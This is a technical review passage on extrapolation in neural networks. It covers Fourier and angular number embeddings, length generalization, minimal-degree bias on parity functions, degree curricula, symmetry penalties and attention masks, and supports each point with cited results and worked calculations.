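Periodic encodings have produced impressive results in arithmetic, but most of the tests draw training and test inputs from the same domain. These tests show how quickly a model learns from samples, but they don't show what it would do on a region left out of training.

*Salsa Fresca* (2024) introduced an angular embedding for attacks on a cryptographic problem that involves adding many integers modulo a large number q. Each integer t becomes the point (cos 2πt/q, sin 2πt/q). One reason for this choice was that learning a separate vector for every integer would require an enormous vocabulary. Another was that earlier work had found that networks trained on modular arithmetic arrange their integer vectors in a circle without being explicitly trained to.

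*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano et al., 2024) used this encoding to train Transformers to add N integers modulo q. For N = 16 and q = 257, 99.8% of answers differed from the correct sum by at most 0.5% of q. The same architecture scored only 1.2% when its training inputs were uniformly random, which is about what guessing would score, since three of the 257 possible answers count as correct at this tolerance.

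The theory of roots of unity makes this failure less surprising. When labels are encoded as roots of unity, the sum of N labels modulo q becomes the single monomial x₁x₂…x_N, which is compact but has degree N. For q = 2, this target is the parity of N bits.

Saxena and colleagues succeeded by including many training examples in which most integers were 0. Because 0 becomes 1 on the circle, these examples are products of only a few varying factors. This cannot fully explain their success, because repeating a different fixed integer worked about as well. The test inputs were new but came from the full domain, and training also included inputs with few or no zeros.

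For multiplication modulo q, Saxena and colleagues went back to a learned vector for each integer, because the angular embedding was designed for addition. With 16 factors, 98% of predictions were off by no more than 1% of q for q = 257, but only 3% were for q = 3,329.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, avoided the extra zeros. For a fraction of the training examples, their model predicts the sum modulo Kq, with K between 4 and 9, so the sum wraps around less often. Each integer has two angles, one for each modulus. For 64 integers and q = 974,269, with 100,000 training examples, 97.0% of answers were within the 5% tolerance, compared with 9.5% for the method of Saxena and colleagues and about 10% for guessing. With a million examples, the older method reached 93.9%. Training and test inputs had the same distribution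 by design, so this comparison measures learning efficiency, not performance on unseen regions.

Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can also make a test easier than it looks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 61, using a third of all pairs for training. About 800 of the 2,494 held-out pairs (a, b) had their mirror image (b, a) in the training set, so the network had already been trained on the answer to b+a when it was tested on a+b. The paper compares this random split with one that keeps each pair and its mirror image in the same set.

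### Fourier number embeddings

Language models usually break a long number into several pieces of text. Fourier number embedding (FoNE) instead represents the whole number x at once, by giving the model the cosine and sine of the angles 2πx/10, 2πx/100, 2πx/1000 and so on. The first angle determines the last digit, the second the last two digits, and so on. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from existing language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had found strong components with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model.

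On addition of six-digit decimals, a Transformer trained from scratch with FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 examples. Models that split numbers into digits or larger pieces needed 409,600. The table below gives test accuracy for three tasks.

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
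| Larger pieces of text | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| One token scaled by the number's value | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

Zhou, Fu and colleagues also tried encoding each digit as an ordinary number in its own coordinate, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7). Its best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. They attribute the difference to layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside the model and makes those for numbers such as 888888 and 999999 nearly alike. FoNE's points on a circle differ in angle, which rescaling does not change.

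The period also mattered. With a base period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52%, because digits such as 2 and 7 are then encoded as the same point and no training procedure can teach the network to tell them apart.

These tests used held-out pairs with the same range of digits as in training, and no region of inputs was missing from the training data. For addition and multiplication, Zhou, Fu and colleagues included each unordered pair only once, so scores could not be inflated by testing a model on a training pair in reverse order.

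Multiplication was the hardest of the three tasks for FoNE. This is consistent with the difference in degree on the circle, but the tasks also used different numbers of digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) discusses the complexity of multiplication as part of its argument against FoNE as a general-purpose encoding.

Periodic patterns in a model's number vectors are also weak evidence of what it can do with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including classical word embeddings. But in an LSTM, an older type of sequence model, the vectors for numbers with the same remainder varied too much for a simple classifier to identify the remainder reliably.

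### Periodic features on longer numbers

Numbers with more digits than any in training form an unseen region. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested addition on such numbers. They fine-tuned each of three language models twice, once on ordinary text and once with added numerical features modelled on FoNE.

| Model and longest training numbers | Added features | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
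|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | no | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | yes | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | no | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | yes | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | no | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | yes | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The features helped most just beyond the training range, and accuracy fell sharply a few digits later. With the features, all three models scored between 97% and 100% on the trained lengths but between 27% and 73% on numbers one or two digits longer, so the scores on trained lengths were little indication of the drop.

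Barman and colleagues also checked whether a simple classifier could recover the last digit of the sum from the Llama model's internal state. The features raised the classifier's accuracy from 12.7% to 84.8%, yet the Llama model still failed on longer numbers. Their test does not show whether the model failed to represent longer numbers or failed to add them.

The geometry of FoNE shows how the first of these could arise. If training numbers have at most six digits, the angle with period 10⁷ never exceeds 36 degrees, and the angles with longer periods hardly change. Longer numbers move these angles to parts of the circle that training never covered, where the training data do not determine how the model should respond.

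In one such test, Zhou, Fu and colleagues combined FoNE with Abacus, a position embedding that marks each digit's place within its number. In this version, the circle encodes single digits, so longer numbers introduce no new angles. They trained the model on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 50. The combination consistently did better than Abacus alone across random seeds.

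## Longer inputs and training in order of difficulty

Length generalization means handling inputs longer than any in training, as in the addition tests above. Making the model larger does not reliably help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones. Minimal-degree bias gives an exact prediction for one simple version of the problem.

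### Length as the number of −1 bits

When all inputs have the same number of bits, an input's length can be defined as the number of −1s it contains. This makes sense for parity, the product of the bits, because multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so a +1 acts like an empty position. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models fine-tuned on parity struggled with test inputs that had more bits, and with those that had the same number of bits but more −1s. Abbe and colleagues set out to explain the failure on inputs with more −1s.

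Suppose the training set contains exactly the inputs with at most r bits equal to −1. By their Theorem 22, exactly one function of degree r or less fits this data, whatever the target. One exists because no r+1 bits are ever all −1 in training, so the usual substitution for a missing pattern turns every product of r+1 bits into smaller products. Repeating the substitution removes every term above degree r. The function is unique because there are as many products of at most r bits as there are training inputs. The lowest-degree function that fits the data is therefore unique, and the degree profile isn't needed to choose it.

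For a parity of k bits, with k greater than r, let s be the number of −1s among those bits. The correct answer is (−1)^s, which the binomial theorem expands as

(1−2)^s = 1 − 2s + 4·(s choose 2) − 8·(s choose 3) + …

The minimal-degree interpolator is this sum cut off after the term with (s choose r). When s is at most r, the missing terms are zero, so the answer is correct. With three bits and r = 1, the sum stops at 1−2s, which is the linear function x₁+x₂+x₃−2.

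| Number of −1s | In training? | Correct product | x₁+x₂+x₃−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | no | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | no | −1 | −5 |

Every unseen answer is off by 4, for a squared error of 16. Half of the eight inputs are unseen, so the mean squared error over the whole domain is 8. Theorem 22 guarantees only that this error exceeds (k−1 choose r)², which is 4 in this case. The bound comes from the constant term alone, which has size (k−1 choose r) in the interpolator and is zero in the target. (The last line of the printed proof has r+1 where it should have r.)

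Including the other coefficients gives the exact error,

1 + Σⱼ (k choose j)·(k−j−1 choose r−j)², with j running from 0 to r.

Suppose a minimal-degree learner is trained on a parity of four bits, using only inputs with at most r bits equal to −1. Its error is 2 for r = 0, 14 for r = 1, 32 for r = 2, 16 for r = 3, and zero for r = 4, when training includes every input. Adding longer inputs (those with more −1s) can therefore increase the error before reducing it, because a higher-degree polynomial grows faster outside the region it fits.

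Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on the parity of all 15 bits, first limiting the training inputs to at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 −1s, then using the full domain for comparison. As they lowered this limit, the coefficient of the product of all 15 bits shrank and the coefficients of low-degree terms grew. This happened even though inputs with at most 10 −1s make up 94% of the domain.

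The perceptron moved in the predicted direction but did not behave like an exact minimal-degree learner. For such a learner, the coefficient of the full product would be zero at every training length below 15 rather than shrinking gradually. With at most 6 −1s in training, the exact minimal-degree interpolator would also have a mean squared error of about 75 million. Theorem 22 identifies this interpolator but does not prove that any network learns it. The theorem for random feature models does not apply here, because it requires a missing region defined by a few bits, and the number of −1s depends on all of them.

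### Coordinates that never varied

Longer inputs often bring new coordinates, such as digits further to the left in an addition problem. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* treats this as the main difficulty in generalizing to longer inputs. It represents a problem of size n with n coordinates that can vary and fixes all later coordinates at a neutral value. For addition, each coordinate is a pair of digits in the same place, one from each number. The problem 1+1234 therefore has size 4 and 123+123 has size 3, although the first is the shorter string.

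If the coordinates are bits and the neutral value is 1, all the later bits are frozen at 1 in small problems. A minimal-degree learner ignores them for the same reason that it ignores a single frozen bit, so it can handle larger problems only if the target does not depend on the later bits. Trained on parity, it would learn the product of the bits that varied. Its answer on a larger input would be right exactly when the later bits contain an even number of −1s.

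This mistake differs from the one in the table, although the target is the same, because a minimal-degree learner's output on long inputs depends on which inputs count as short. If the third of three bits is frozen at 1, the learner learns x₁x₂, and its squared error on every unseen input is 4. If training instead allows one −1 in any position, the squared error is 16.

The paper proves a no-free-lunch theorem for this setting and concludes that the missing knowledge about the new coordinates has to be built into the model's design. It suggests, for example, projecting the inputs onto chosen directions before they enter a random feature model.

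The paper's example of this uses the target 4x₁+3x₂ with x₂ frozen at 1, and it replaces the inputs with 0.8x₁+0.6x₂ and 0.6x₁−0.8x₂. The example does not work because the new inputs are a rotation of the original axes (with a reflection), which leaves the distribution of normally distributed first-layer weights unchanged. The model therefore learns the same function as before, and the minimal-degree prediction is still 4x₁+3. Keeping only the input 0.8x₁+0.6x₂ would supply the missing knowledge, because the only straight line in this input that fits the training data is 5(0.8x₁+0.6x₂), which equals the target.

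### Position embeddings

The paper's more useful analysis concerns position embeddings. It studies a simplified attention layer that outputs a weighted sum of the bits up to the last −1. The weight on each bit depends only on its position i and the position n of that last −1.

With absolute position embeddings, each position has its own trainable vector, and the weight for the pair (i, n) is the product of two such vectors. Training on problems of size 3 sends no gradient to the vectors for positions 4 and beyond, so they keep their starting values. If those values are very small, the layer outputs almost zero on every larger problem.

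With relative position embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance n−i. Suppose the target is the bit just before the last −1. Training on problems of size 3 is enough for the layer to learn a weight of 1 for distance 1 and 0 for distances 0 and 2. The layer then gives the right answer at any size, because distances absent from training keep a weight of 0. The paper proves that this works exactly when every distance the target uses also occurs in training.

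The paper describes both results as minimal-degree bias in different bases. In the absolute version, the basic functions correspond to pairs of positions. In the relative version, all pairs at the same distance share one basic function, so a rule that applies everywhere has a single coefficient, which short problems can determine. This helps show how architecture changes which function counts as simplest, but degree itself plays little part in the proofs. The training data either fix a coefficient or leave it free, and training leaves the free ones at or near zero. Any rule that favoured small coefficients would therefore select the same function.

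Relative distance is not always the right information, because in a string such as 12+345= the distance between matching digits depends on the lengths of the numbers. But matching digits are the same number of places after the special symbol that precedes their number (the start marker, the plus sign or the equals sign). The paper's proposed embedding, RPE-Square, therefore compares two distances, each measured from a symbol that the model learns to identify.

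The researchers tested RPE-Square in GPT-2. On a copying task with training strings of 1 to 5 symbols, the model with RPE-Square copied strings of up to 10 symbols almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, while the model with ordinary relative embeddings showed almost no length generalization. For addition, they trained the models on 10,000 problems of up to four digits, written with the last digit first. After 200,000 steps, the model with RPE-Square was nearly perfect on five-digit problems, and the model with ordinary relative embeddings failed.

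They also tried parity with its intermediate results written out, and multiplication and division by a single digit. Of the six embeddings they compared, only RPE-Square and Abacus achieved substantial length generalization, and RPE-Square did better overall. The tests extend addition by only one digit and the other tasks to twice the training length, so they provide little evidence about much longer inputs. RPE-Square's success also depends on its designers having known how these strings are laid out.

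### Choosing the simplest program

Degree is only one way to rank the functions that fit the training data. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study an idealized learner, the Minimum-Complexity Interpolator, which receives every string up to some length N with the correct answers and returns the least complex program that fits. Complexity can be any measure that puts a finite number of programs below each level, such as program length.

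They ask how large N must be for the learner to be right on strings of every length. If the correct program has complexity at most c, the answer is the smallest N at which every two different functions of complexity at most c disagree on some training string. With a smaller N, two of these functions would fit the same data, and a learner that chose one would be wrong whenever the other was the target. With this N, every incorrect program that fits the data is more complex than the correct one. No learner can guarantee success with a smaller N, so choosing the simplest program that fits the data is optimal in this sense.

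A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of c states it is in. Its outputs on strings of length up to 2c−2 are enough to determine its outputs on all longer strings. Parity needs two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. A learner that prefers few states would therefore learn parity for strings of every length from the seven binary strings with at most two symbols. A minimal-degree learner given inputs with at most two −1s would instead fit a quadratic and fail on inputs with more −1s. The results differ because the first learner measures simplicity by number of states and the second by degree.

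Automata describe Transformers poorly, so Chen and colleagues also analyse C-RASP, a language related to RASP-L. C-RASP programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. For simple one-layer programs, the sufficient length grows at most as the square of the largest constant in the program. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, the bound is that constant raised to a power proportional to the number of counting conditions in the first layer.

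Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that no such bound exists for two-layer C-RASP programs in general, nor for Transformers with two or more layers. If someone could compute a safe training length from the size of a program, they could decide whether two programs always agree by running both on every string up to that length. But for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, there is a two-layer program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution, so the required length must grow faster than any computable function of program size.

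The result depends on how precisely the Transformer can calculate. Yang and colleagues show that if precision stays at a fixed number of bits as inputs get longer, a length exponential in the program's size is enough, and some programs require it.

These are worst cases over all programs of a given size, so a particular task may not require long training strings. They also concern a learner that no one could run in practice. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits a data set is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Chen and colleagues chose this learner to avoid the complications of gradient descent, so their theory does not predict which function a trained Transformer will reach. It does show that even a perfect preference for simple programs may not be enough if the training strings are too short.

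### The Degree-Curriculum

If short inputs lead a network to a low-degree function, training on them first might help it learn a high-degree one later. Abbe and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called the Degree-Curriculum. Curriculum learning is the general practice of presenting easy examples before hard ones, and here an example counts as easy if it contains few −1s. The algorithm has these steps:

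1. Choose an increasing list of limits on the number of −1s, ending with the total number of bits.
2. Train on the examples that fall within the current limit until the loss drops below a threshold.
3. Move to the next limit and continue from the current weights.

For a parity of three bits, a minimal-degree learner would pass through these functions:

| Most −1s allowed | Function that fits |
|---|---|
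| 1 | x₁+x₂+x₃−2 |
| 2 | x₁x₂+x₁x₃+x₂x₃−x₁−x₂−x₃+1 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ |

Each new product adds one bit to a product already present. Earlier theory showed that networks need far fewer examples to learn functions with this structure, called staircases, than to learn a single product of the same degree. A single product is hard to learn because, on uniformly random inputs, it is uncorrelated with every smaller product of its bits, so finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve predictions. When inputs contain few −1s, each relevant bit is correlated with the answer by itself. The coefficients change from stage to stage and the smaller products eventually disappear, but the network keeps what it has learned about which bits matter.

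Abbe and colleagues tested the algorithm on the parities of 16 and 30 bits, using a multilayer perceptron and a fixed set of uniformly random examples. The limits were 4, 8, 12 and 16 for 16 bits, and every number from 1 to 30 for 30 bits. They used the learning rate that suited ordinary training for both methods. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed to learn each parity. Ordinary training failed on 30 bits even with 100,000 examples, while the same network learned the parity from fewer examples when trained with the curriculum.

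The 30-bit run cannot have followed the staircase from the bottom. A random 30-bit input has at most one −1 with a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the earliest stages were almost certainly empty. A sample of 100,000 random examples should contain about three with at most four −1s and 16 with at most five, far too few to determine a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 30 bits. The benefit is real, but it probably comes more from the correlations in short inputs than from a sequence of exact minimal-degree interpolators. The test also leaves out no region of inputs, since the last stage uses the whole sample. The curriculum reduces the number of examples needed and does not improve performance on unseen inputs.

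### Proofs that the order helps

At about the same time, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) proved in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a two-stage curriculum greatly reduces the computation needed to learn parities. In the first stage, each bit is independently +1 with a probability p close to 1. In the second, all inputs are equally likely.

Let μ = 2p−1 be the average value of a bit in the first stage. The covariance between a parity of k bits and one of its own bits is then

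μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

while for any other bit it is zero. With 20 relevant bits and p = 39/40, the covariance is about 0.037. On uniform inputs, where μ = 0, it vanishes for every bit and the relevant ones do not stand out.

The proof uses this difference. One step on a large batch of first-stage examples identifies the relevant bits in the first layer of a two-layer network, and the second stage then trains the output layer. With a loss function designed for the analysis, the total computation grows roughly as d³k⁸ for d input bits. With the more common hinge loss, the bound is about d¹⁹ and requires k to be at most d/2. Both results assume an even k. When all the data are uniform, gradient methods with limited precision need a number of operations that grows like d to a power proportional to k.

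The proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time, with starting weights and learning rates chosen for the purpose, and that the learner can request labelled examples from any distribution of this kind. In a more ordinary experiment, Cornacchia and Mossel trained both layers of a network with 100 hidden units on a parity of 20 out of 100 bits. In the first stage p was 39/40, so inputs had an average of 2.5 −1s. The network fitted these inputs but remained at chance on uniform ones, another failure of length generalization. After the switch to uniform inputs, its error fell quickly, and it learned the parity within 16,000 epochs. A network trained without the curriculum had made no progress after 25,000 epochs.

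Starting with short inputs does not help when they follow a different rule from long ones. Cornacchia and Mossel construct functions that equal one parity when the number of +1s is below a threshold and an unrelated parity when it is above. The network then learns nothing about one side of the threshold from a first stage of training on the other. They prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a function of this type that fully connected networks of reasonable size fail to learn when trained by noisy gradient descent. They conjecture that changing gradually from one input distribution to the other would succeed.

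*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) makes a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same data. Most of the inputs are uniform, but a small fraction ρ are drawn to have few −1s. In the curriculum, these sparse examples are identified by counting their −1s and used first. If ρ is below about d^(−4) and k is a constant of at least 6, a two-layer network trained this way learns the parity in about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the ordering, any network of similar size needs at least about d² steps.

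The proof of success again assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time with a specially designed loss. The lower bound for unordered training covers only gradient descent with added noise, because no known technique proves such bounds for the ordinary version. It also assumes batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, that means one short input in every 100 million and batches of 10¹⁶ examples, which is far from any real training run. In the paper's experiments, the curriculum had an advantage in a broader range of settings.

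## Ways to change what is learned on unseen inputs

Training in order of difficulty does not determine the answers in a region that training never reaches. If the lowest-degree answer is wrong there, something besides the training answers has to favour another function that fits them. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how much someone must already know about the target.

### A penalty for asymmetry

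The target f₃, the sum of products of three neighbouring bits on a circle, stays the same when every bit moves one place around, but its minimal-degree interpolator does not. Abbe and colleagues used this difference to steer a Transformer away from the minimal-degree answer. They added a penalty to the training loss:

average over x and π of (f(x) − f(π(x)))²,

where π is a random permutation of the 15 positions. The penalty needs no labels, so it can compare the output at an unseen input with the output at a seen one, which the ordinary loss never does.

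The penalty reduced the mean squared error over the whole domain from 8.14, close to the minimal-degree value of 8, to 0.95. If the penalized network's function lies on the line between the minimal-degree interpolator and the target, its error is 8(1−α)², where α is the leakage, so α is about 0.66. The squared error on the unseen inputs alone would then be about 7.6, compared with 64 for the minimal-degree interpolator. This is a large improvement, but the network still has not recovered f₃.

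One reason may be that the penalty uses the wrong symmetry. Abbe and colleagues drew π from all permutations of the positions, but only 30 of these 1.3 trillion permutations leave f₃ unchanged, namely the 15 shifts and the same shifts with the order reversed. The penalty is therefore nonzero even for the true target, f₃. Averaged over all inputs, it is about 29 for f₃ and about 38 for the minimal-degree interpolator, so it still favours the target.

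But neither function minimizes the penalty. A model that could set each unseen output separately would minimize it by giving every unseen input the average answer for seen inputs with the same number of −1s. That function has an error of about 1.9 over the whole domain, twice that of the trained Transformer, so the penalty evidently worked together with other tendencies of the network.

A penalty restricted to shifts would be far more informative. Any unseen input has −1 in its first three positions, and some shift moves it into the seen domain unless all 15 bits are −1. An interpolator that is unchanged by every shift must therefore equal f₃ on every input except the one whose bits are all −1. But using this penalty requires knowing that the bits form a circle.

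### Knowing which symmetry to impose

One can also impose a symmetry after training by averaging the network's outputs over all the transformed copies of an input. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) reviews a theorem by Elesedy and Zaidi that this averaging never increases the mean squared error if both the target and the input distribution have the symmetry. The guarantee does not hold if the distribution lacks the symmetry.

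The minimal-degree interpolator of f₃ illustrates both cases. Averaging it over the 15 shifts reduces its error on uniformly distributed inputs from 8 to 2. The training distribution lacks the symmetry because it omits one pattern in one place. On the seen domain, averaging raises the error from 0 to about 1.5, since some shifted copies of seen inputs fall in the unseen region, where the interpolator is wrong. Averaging would therefore look harmful if it were evaluated only on data like the training set.

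For some targets, a natural symmetry does not help. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves both x₁x₂ and x₁+x₂−1 unchanged, so a penalty based on that swap cannot distinguish them. Reversing both signs does distinguish them, because it changes the sum but not the product. But it also turns (1,1) into (−1,−1), so knowing that the target has this symmetry amounts to knowing its value at the unseen input (−1,−1).

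The same holds for the quadratic target f₁, whose seen inputs all satisfy x₁x₂x₃ = 1. Reversing the sign of every coordinate leaves f₁ unchanged but always turns a seen input into an unseen one. This symmetry would determine f₁ on every unseen input, but the training examples can't confirm or refute it because they never include both an input and its reversal.

This limits what a method can gain by learning the symmetry from data, a step that Abbe and colleagues left to later work. *LieAugmenter* (2025) describes one such method and tests it on the function x₁+x₂+x₃+x₄²−x₅², with inputs drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. The method correctly found that the first three inputs are interchangeable. Its training data covered the whole range, whereas the training data for f₁ leaves out the comparisons needed to learn the symmetry.

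Symmetry helps more clearly when the held-out inputs are scattered through the domain. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, studied tasks such as modular addition, which is commutative and associative. They measured how much a network's predictions differed between inputs that these rules make equivalent. Across 20 runs per task, networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy once this measure fell below a threshold, and encouraging the symmetries during training made networks generalize sooner. When the gaps are scattered, the training set usually contains b+a if a+b is missing, but when a whole region is missing, both may be missing.

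### Masking attention

Ma and colleagues changed the architecture instead of the loss. In ordinary attention, each position has a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Ma and colleagues add a mask M with one trainable number for each pair of positions:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√h + log σ(M)).

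Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, h is the length of each vector, σ is the sigmoid function, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The added term multiplies each weight by σ(M) before this normalization. For the tasks on bits, entries of M start at +20 for pairs that should interact and −20 for all others. At the start, the pairs that should interact therefore keep almost their full weight, and the others keep about two billionths of theirs.

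They compared the mask with two earlier methods that set the initial query and key weights so that attention starts in the same pattern. One computes the weights with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorization, and the other finds them by gradient descent. The results are averages over five runs.

| Task | Default, seen | Default, unseen | SVD start, unseen | Gradient-descent start, unseen | Mask, seen | Mask, unseen |
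|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| f₃ | 93.6% | 4.1% | 59.1% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Three-bit majority | 100% | 60.1% | 64.2% | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth task, f₁, has outputs other than ±1, so Ma and colleagues report only squared error for it. On unseen inputs, the error was 14.98 for the default Transformer, 14.25 and 15.11 for the two structured starts, and 5.44 with the mask.

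### The mask outlasts training

The structured starts match the intended attention pattern about as closely as the mask does, and on f₃ the gradient-descent start matches it more closely. The structured starts fail because training changes the queries and keys. Ma and colleagues measured how far attention moved from its starting pattern using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By the end of training, the divergence was between 2.2 and 2.9 with the structured starts, and between 0.01 and 0.21 with the mask. For comparison, replacing attention split between two positions with attention spread evenly over all 15 gives a divergence of 2.0.

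Their explanation comes from the gradients. The derivative of attention weight pᵢ with respect to mask entry mⱼ is

pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)σ(−mⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For an open entry, σ(−mⱼ) is about two billionths. For a closed entry, the attention weight pⱼ is itself close to zero. The derivative is therefore tiny in both cases. Gradients for queries and keys also shrink where the attention weights are close to zero, but they lack the factor σ(−mⱼ). For open pairs they can therefore stay much larger, and their size depends on the length of the query and key vectors.

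Ma and colleagues caution that smaller gradients do not always mean smaller steps. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales each gradient, so a step is usually at most about as large as the learning rate, which was at most 0.001. Moving an entry from 20 to 0 would take roughly 20,000 steps. Training made ninety passes through at most 32,768 inputs in batches of 256, so it took at most about 11,500 steps. It could hardly have erased the mask even if every step had moved the entries toward 0.

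The controls show that the pattern matters, not the extra parameters. The next table gives accuracy on unseen inputs for different starting masks. Its second column shows how strongly each mask initially favours open pairs over closed ones.

| Starting mask | Initial advantage | x₁x₂ | f₃ | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | none | 0% | 1.7% | 70.3% |
| Random | no task pattern | 0% | 0.9% | 60.0% |
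| Task pattern, ±1 | 2.7 times | 0% | 20.4% | 70.0% |
| Task pattern, ±5 | 150 times | 0% | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| Task pattern, ±10 | 22,000 times | 59.0% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Task pattern, ±20 | 490 million times | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Task pattern, held fixed | same pattern as above | 80.0% | 99.2% | 100% |

For x₁x₂, even a 150-fold preference for the right pairs did not change the result, so an only mildly informative mask may also leave the minimal-degree answer unchanged.

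### Errors behind the accuracy scores

The mask reduced the error on f₁ from 14.98 to 5.44, but this is still slightly worse than the 4.81 a model would get by always outputting 0 on the unseen inputs. On those inputs the minimal-degree interpolator equals −f₁, so a function with leakage α outputs (2α−1)f₁ and has an error of 19.25(1−α)². An error of 5.44 therefore corresponds to a leakage of about 0.47. The masked network seems to have reached a nearly even mixture of f₁ and −f₁, which almost cancel.

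The masked networks came much closer to the target on the other tasks. If the test inputs cover the domain evenly, their losses imply a leakage of at least about 94% for x₁x₂, 96% for f₃ and 88% for majority.

One result does not fit this reading. With the fixed mask, accuracy on x₁x₂ averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 44.7, which is what four runs at 100% and one at 0% would give. But a run with the wrong sign on every unseen input would have a loss of at least 0.25 over the whole domain, so the five-run average would be at least 0.05, and the reported average is 0.029. Perhaps the accuracy measure required more than the right sign, or the loss and the accuracy came from different points in training. If the test set contained fewer unseen inputs than the full domain does, the leakage estimates for x₁x₂ would also change, including the earlier 41% for the default network. The calculation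 for f₁ avoids this problem because Ma and colleagues report its error on unseen inputs separately.

### How much of the answer the mask contains

One objection is that the mask gives the network part of the solution. For x₁x₂, it identifies which two of the 15 bits matter. For majority, it provides more help, because designing it required knowing both the majority function and the minimal-degree interpolator to be avoided. Ma and colleagues note that this interpolator relies on products of two votes, and they block attention between different positions to discourage those products.

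Identifying the relevant bits with a mask does not rule out the sum x₁+x₂−1, which depends only on x₁ and x₂, as the product does. Ma and colleagues argue that without the mask, other inputs may interfere with extrapolation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Transformer of Abbe and colleagues kept a strong bias toward the sum even when there were few irrelevant inputs. It remains unclear why the mask favors the product.

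But if the true target had been x₁+x₂−1, the seen examples would have been identical, and the same mask would have produced the same network, which would have been wrong on every unseen input. The mask replaces one assumption about unseen inputs with another, which is correct here because its designers knew the target. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "in effect an oracle assumption". They consider such knowledge natural in logic, arithmetic and vision, but less so in language.

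The assumption does less harm when the training data can correct it. On multiplication of three-digit numbers, with 3% of all pairs used for training, the mask raised the share of completely correct answers from 6.5% to 77.5%. On addition, with 0.4% of pairs, it raised the share from 1.0% to 60.4%. In image classification, where the mask encodes only a rough preference for nearby parts of the picture, accuracy on the CIFAR-100 benchmark rose from 77.3% to 82.1%. A fixed mask reached 79.8%, so adjusting the pattern during training helped. The held-out examples in these tests came from the same domain as the training examples, and the tests measure how efficiently a network learns from data.

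### Evidence from later steps

Another approach keeps the architecture but changes what the training data determine. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used cellular automata, which are rows of two-valued cells that all update at each step by a fixed local rule. In the main test, with values written as ±1, a cell's next value is the product of its current value and those of its two neighbours. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns wherever it occurred.

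Training on single steps is the familiar problem of learning x₁x₂x₃ with one pattern missing, and the minimal-degree interpolator has the wrong sign on that pattern. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour prediction and several kernel methods also get it wrong. Changing any one bit of the missing pattern reverses the correct answer, so the most similar training examples all have the opposite label.

Gray instead trained a two-layer Transformer to predict four consecutive rows, using its predictions for each row as the input for the next. A wrong value at the hidden pattern then causes errors in later rows, at cells that the training loss includes. A constraint solver confirmed that one step leaves the hidden outcome undetermined and that two steps determine it completely. The minimal-degree function no longer fits the training data, so the network can reach the right answer without changing its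 preference among functions that fit.

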